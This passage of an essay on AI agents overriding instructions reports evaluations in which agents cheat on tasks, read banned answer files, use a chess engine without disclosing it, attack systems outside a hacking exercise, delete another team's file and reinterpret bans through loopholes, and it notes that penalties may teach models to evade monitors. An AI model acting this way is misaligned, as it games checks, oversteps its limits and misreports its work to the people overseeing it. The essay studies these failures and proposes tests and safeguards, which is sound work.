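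These cases fit most of the definition of an override. The researchers measured the default behavior and then forbade it in later prompts, and many agents showed that they had registered the problem. METR suggests that the habit comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens any strategy that earns a high score. One condition is less secure because the agents were also instructed to do well on the task, and on the hardest tasks they may have had no honest way to do so. Some of the cheating may therefore resemble the conflicts between two instructions that Geng and colleagues studied.

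### When the rule is unclear

An agent may break a rule because it read the rule differently than intended. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra plays chess against a strong program. The prompt describes the game as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final report. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability.

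When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used no engine in five games and lost all five. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. Since only a win counted, Astra gave up almost all chance of a good score once the wording was clear. That makes the original 20 games weak evidence of an override, although the missing disclosure still looks bad.

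In a comment on the post, Brendan Long compares such a model to a genie that needs extremely precise wishes. Hoang could try 41 wordings to see which worked, but someone using an agent for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. This is a practical problem even if the model didn't knowingly break a rule. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding but may do little against a strong habit.

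Misunderstanding may also explain some of the cheating in tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking tasks, each with a defined scope and rules. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. When AISI asked about these actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

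### Models that comply

Some current systems seem not to have this problem. Three image models drew every requested time in the clock experiment, and GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the planted files under either of the two most specific bans. Across the 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in only 0.8% of runs.

These results show that an override is not an unavoidable feature of generative models. They are less reassuring about any particular system. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the exact ban in none of 88 runs, but if its true rate were 3.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record:

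(1 − 0.033)⁸⁸ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, an agent given 1,000 similar tasks would break the rule about 33 times. Compliance in one test also may not carry over to another. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the same model raising concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's hacking exercises and then taking those actions.

Cheating rates also vary widely between products. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's tests. These figures are better evidence of how strong the habit is than of overrides, because cheating overrides an instruction only when the prompt forbade the shortcut.

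### Reasoning in unusual cases

According to the fourth premise, people need explicit instructions most when they want something the system wouldn't otherwise do.

But a capable model may reason longest about unusual requests. The preview version of o1 wrote longer reasoning when the right answer was improbable, and more reasoning has often improved compliance. If this held generally, the fourth premise would be much weaker, because a model would be most careful when its habits were least useful.

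The agents' written reasoning shows how a model can consider a warning and still interpret it in a way that permits the shortcut. In one run with the general warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the reference solution might be the exploit it had been told to avoid, then concluded that it was valid problem-solving. In a password-cracking task, Claude Opus 5 was warned of an information leak but still looked up the reference solution's method, reasoning that a method is different from an answer.

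Prasad and colleagues tested whether agents would cheat less if asked to reflect. Before submitting their work, agents had to label each experiment as valid or not and briefly justify the label. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents cheated in 35 of 63 without this step and 40 of 71 with it, or about 56% in both cases.

Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks in the runs with a general warning. They measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task honestly, so longer runs, which give more opportunities to cheat, could explain some of the difference. However, half of the first violations came in the first quarter of a run. Extra reasoning about how to finish a hard task doesn't help if the agent has already decided that it may use the answer file.

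### One order, read two ways

Short instructions work only because training regularities fill in what they leave out. A user who asks an agent to free up space on a shared computer shouldn't have to say that other people's files matter. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That agent needed a stronger habit of caution about other people's files.

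Bans also rely on the system understanding what they leave unstated. When told not to read the content of the admin folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the scripts inside. That interpretation arguably fits the wording, but it defeats the purpose of the ban. A system that followed every instruction literally would need a separate rule for every loophole.

A prior should sometimes outweigh the literal wording of an instruction. Suppose an office usually orders 20 boxes of printer paper, and its purchasing agent receives a request for 200, which may be a typo for 20. Assume that out of 1,000 orders, 998 are meant to be for 20 boxes and two for 200, and that staff type an extra zero in one of every 200 orders meant to be for 20. About seven orders will then ask for 200 boxes, and about five of those will be mistakes.

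| How the agent reads "200" | Five mistaken orders | Two genuine orders | All 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally, and buys 200 | 180 boxes too many each time | Correct | 99.5% correct |
| Charitably, and buys 20 | Correct | 180 boxes too few each time | 99.8% correct |

The charitable agent is right more often, and most people would call it more helpful, but it gets every genuine large order wrong. In those two cases it overrides the instruction and the office doesn't get the paper it ordered, even though the agent's reasoning was sound given how rare large orders are.

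Which reading is better depends on what the errors cost. If each mistake costs $100, the literal agent costs the office $500 over the seven orders and the charitable one $200. If running out of paper ruins a $1,000 mailing each time, the charitable agent costs $2,000 and the literal one still costs $500. The agent can often avoid the choice by taking a minute or so to ask whether the user meant 200, but only if it notices the conflict and doesn't settle it silently.

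This weakens any general case for making models follow the wording of instructions more closely. A weaker prior would help when a large order is intended, but hurt when the quantity is a typing error. The model trained on examples of good AI behaviour is another reason for caution, because its prior supplied the better answer when the prompt gave little guidance.

### Training the conflict away

Developers can remove many of these conflicts once they know about them, and some disappear without anyone identifying them. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows five unusual image prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, over three years. In June 2022, the best available generator got none of them right. It often combined the parts in the most plausible way, putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. In June 2025, GPT-4o got all five right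 on the first try, though it still failed on a longer, more detailed prompt.

This is good evidence that general progress can weaken overrides, but the clock experiment showed more than a year later that some remain. A habit can survive in a narrow area that nobody has tested, and the developer will have no reason to correct it.

Cheating is harder to train away than a familiar pose, because training depends on catching it. If a monitor penalises every instance it detects, a model can learn either to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR warns that the penalty may teach the model to evade the monitor, and prefers to repair the scoring program so that the exploit no longer works. If detected cheating fell after such training, researchers would therefore need a separate check that the model had stopped cheating, such as planting shortcuts that the monitor had never covered.

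### What to test and what to change

The office's paper orders show why an average score is a poor test of whether an agent follows instructions. The agent that failed on every genuine large order had the higher overall accuracy. A useful test needs a control run and cases where the instruction conflicts with what the model learned in training, like those in the clock experiment. A test for agents should also include both a general rule and an exact one, since several models broke only the general rule.

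Testers also need to look at what the system does, because a system that explains an instruction correctly may still not follow it. For example, o3 could explain that its plan was not what the user wanted. An agent's report of what it did can also be misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. A log of opened files, like the one Roth and colleagues used, doesn't depend on the agent's account.

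If a model still fails to follow a clearly worded instruction, repeating it more firmly is unlikely to be enough. Developers can strengthen the instruction's signal inside the model if they have access to its internals. They can also change the examples or rewards behind the habit, as OpenAI did after it traced the source of the goblins in ChatGPT's metaphors. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer may not have to retrain from scratch. Their method lowered average performance on seven capability tests by at most four percentage points.

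It may be quicker to remove an agent's opportunity to break a rule. A developer who keeps the answer files on a separate, secure computer doesn't have to rely on the agent to obey a ban on reading them. In one AISI exercise, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because AISI had already secured those systems.
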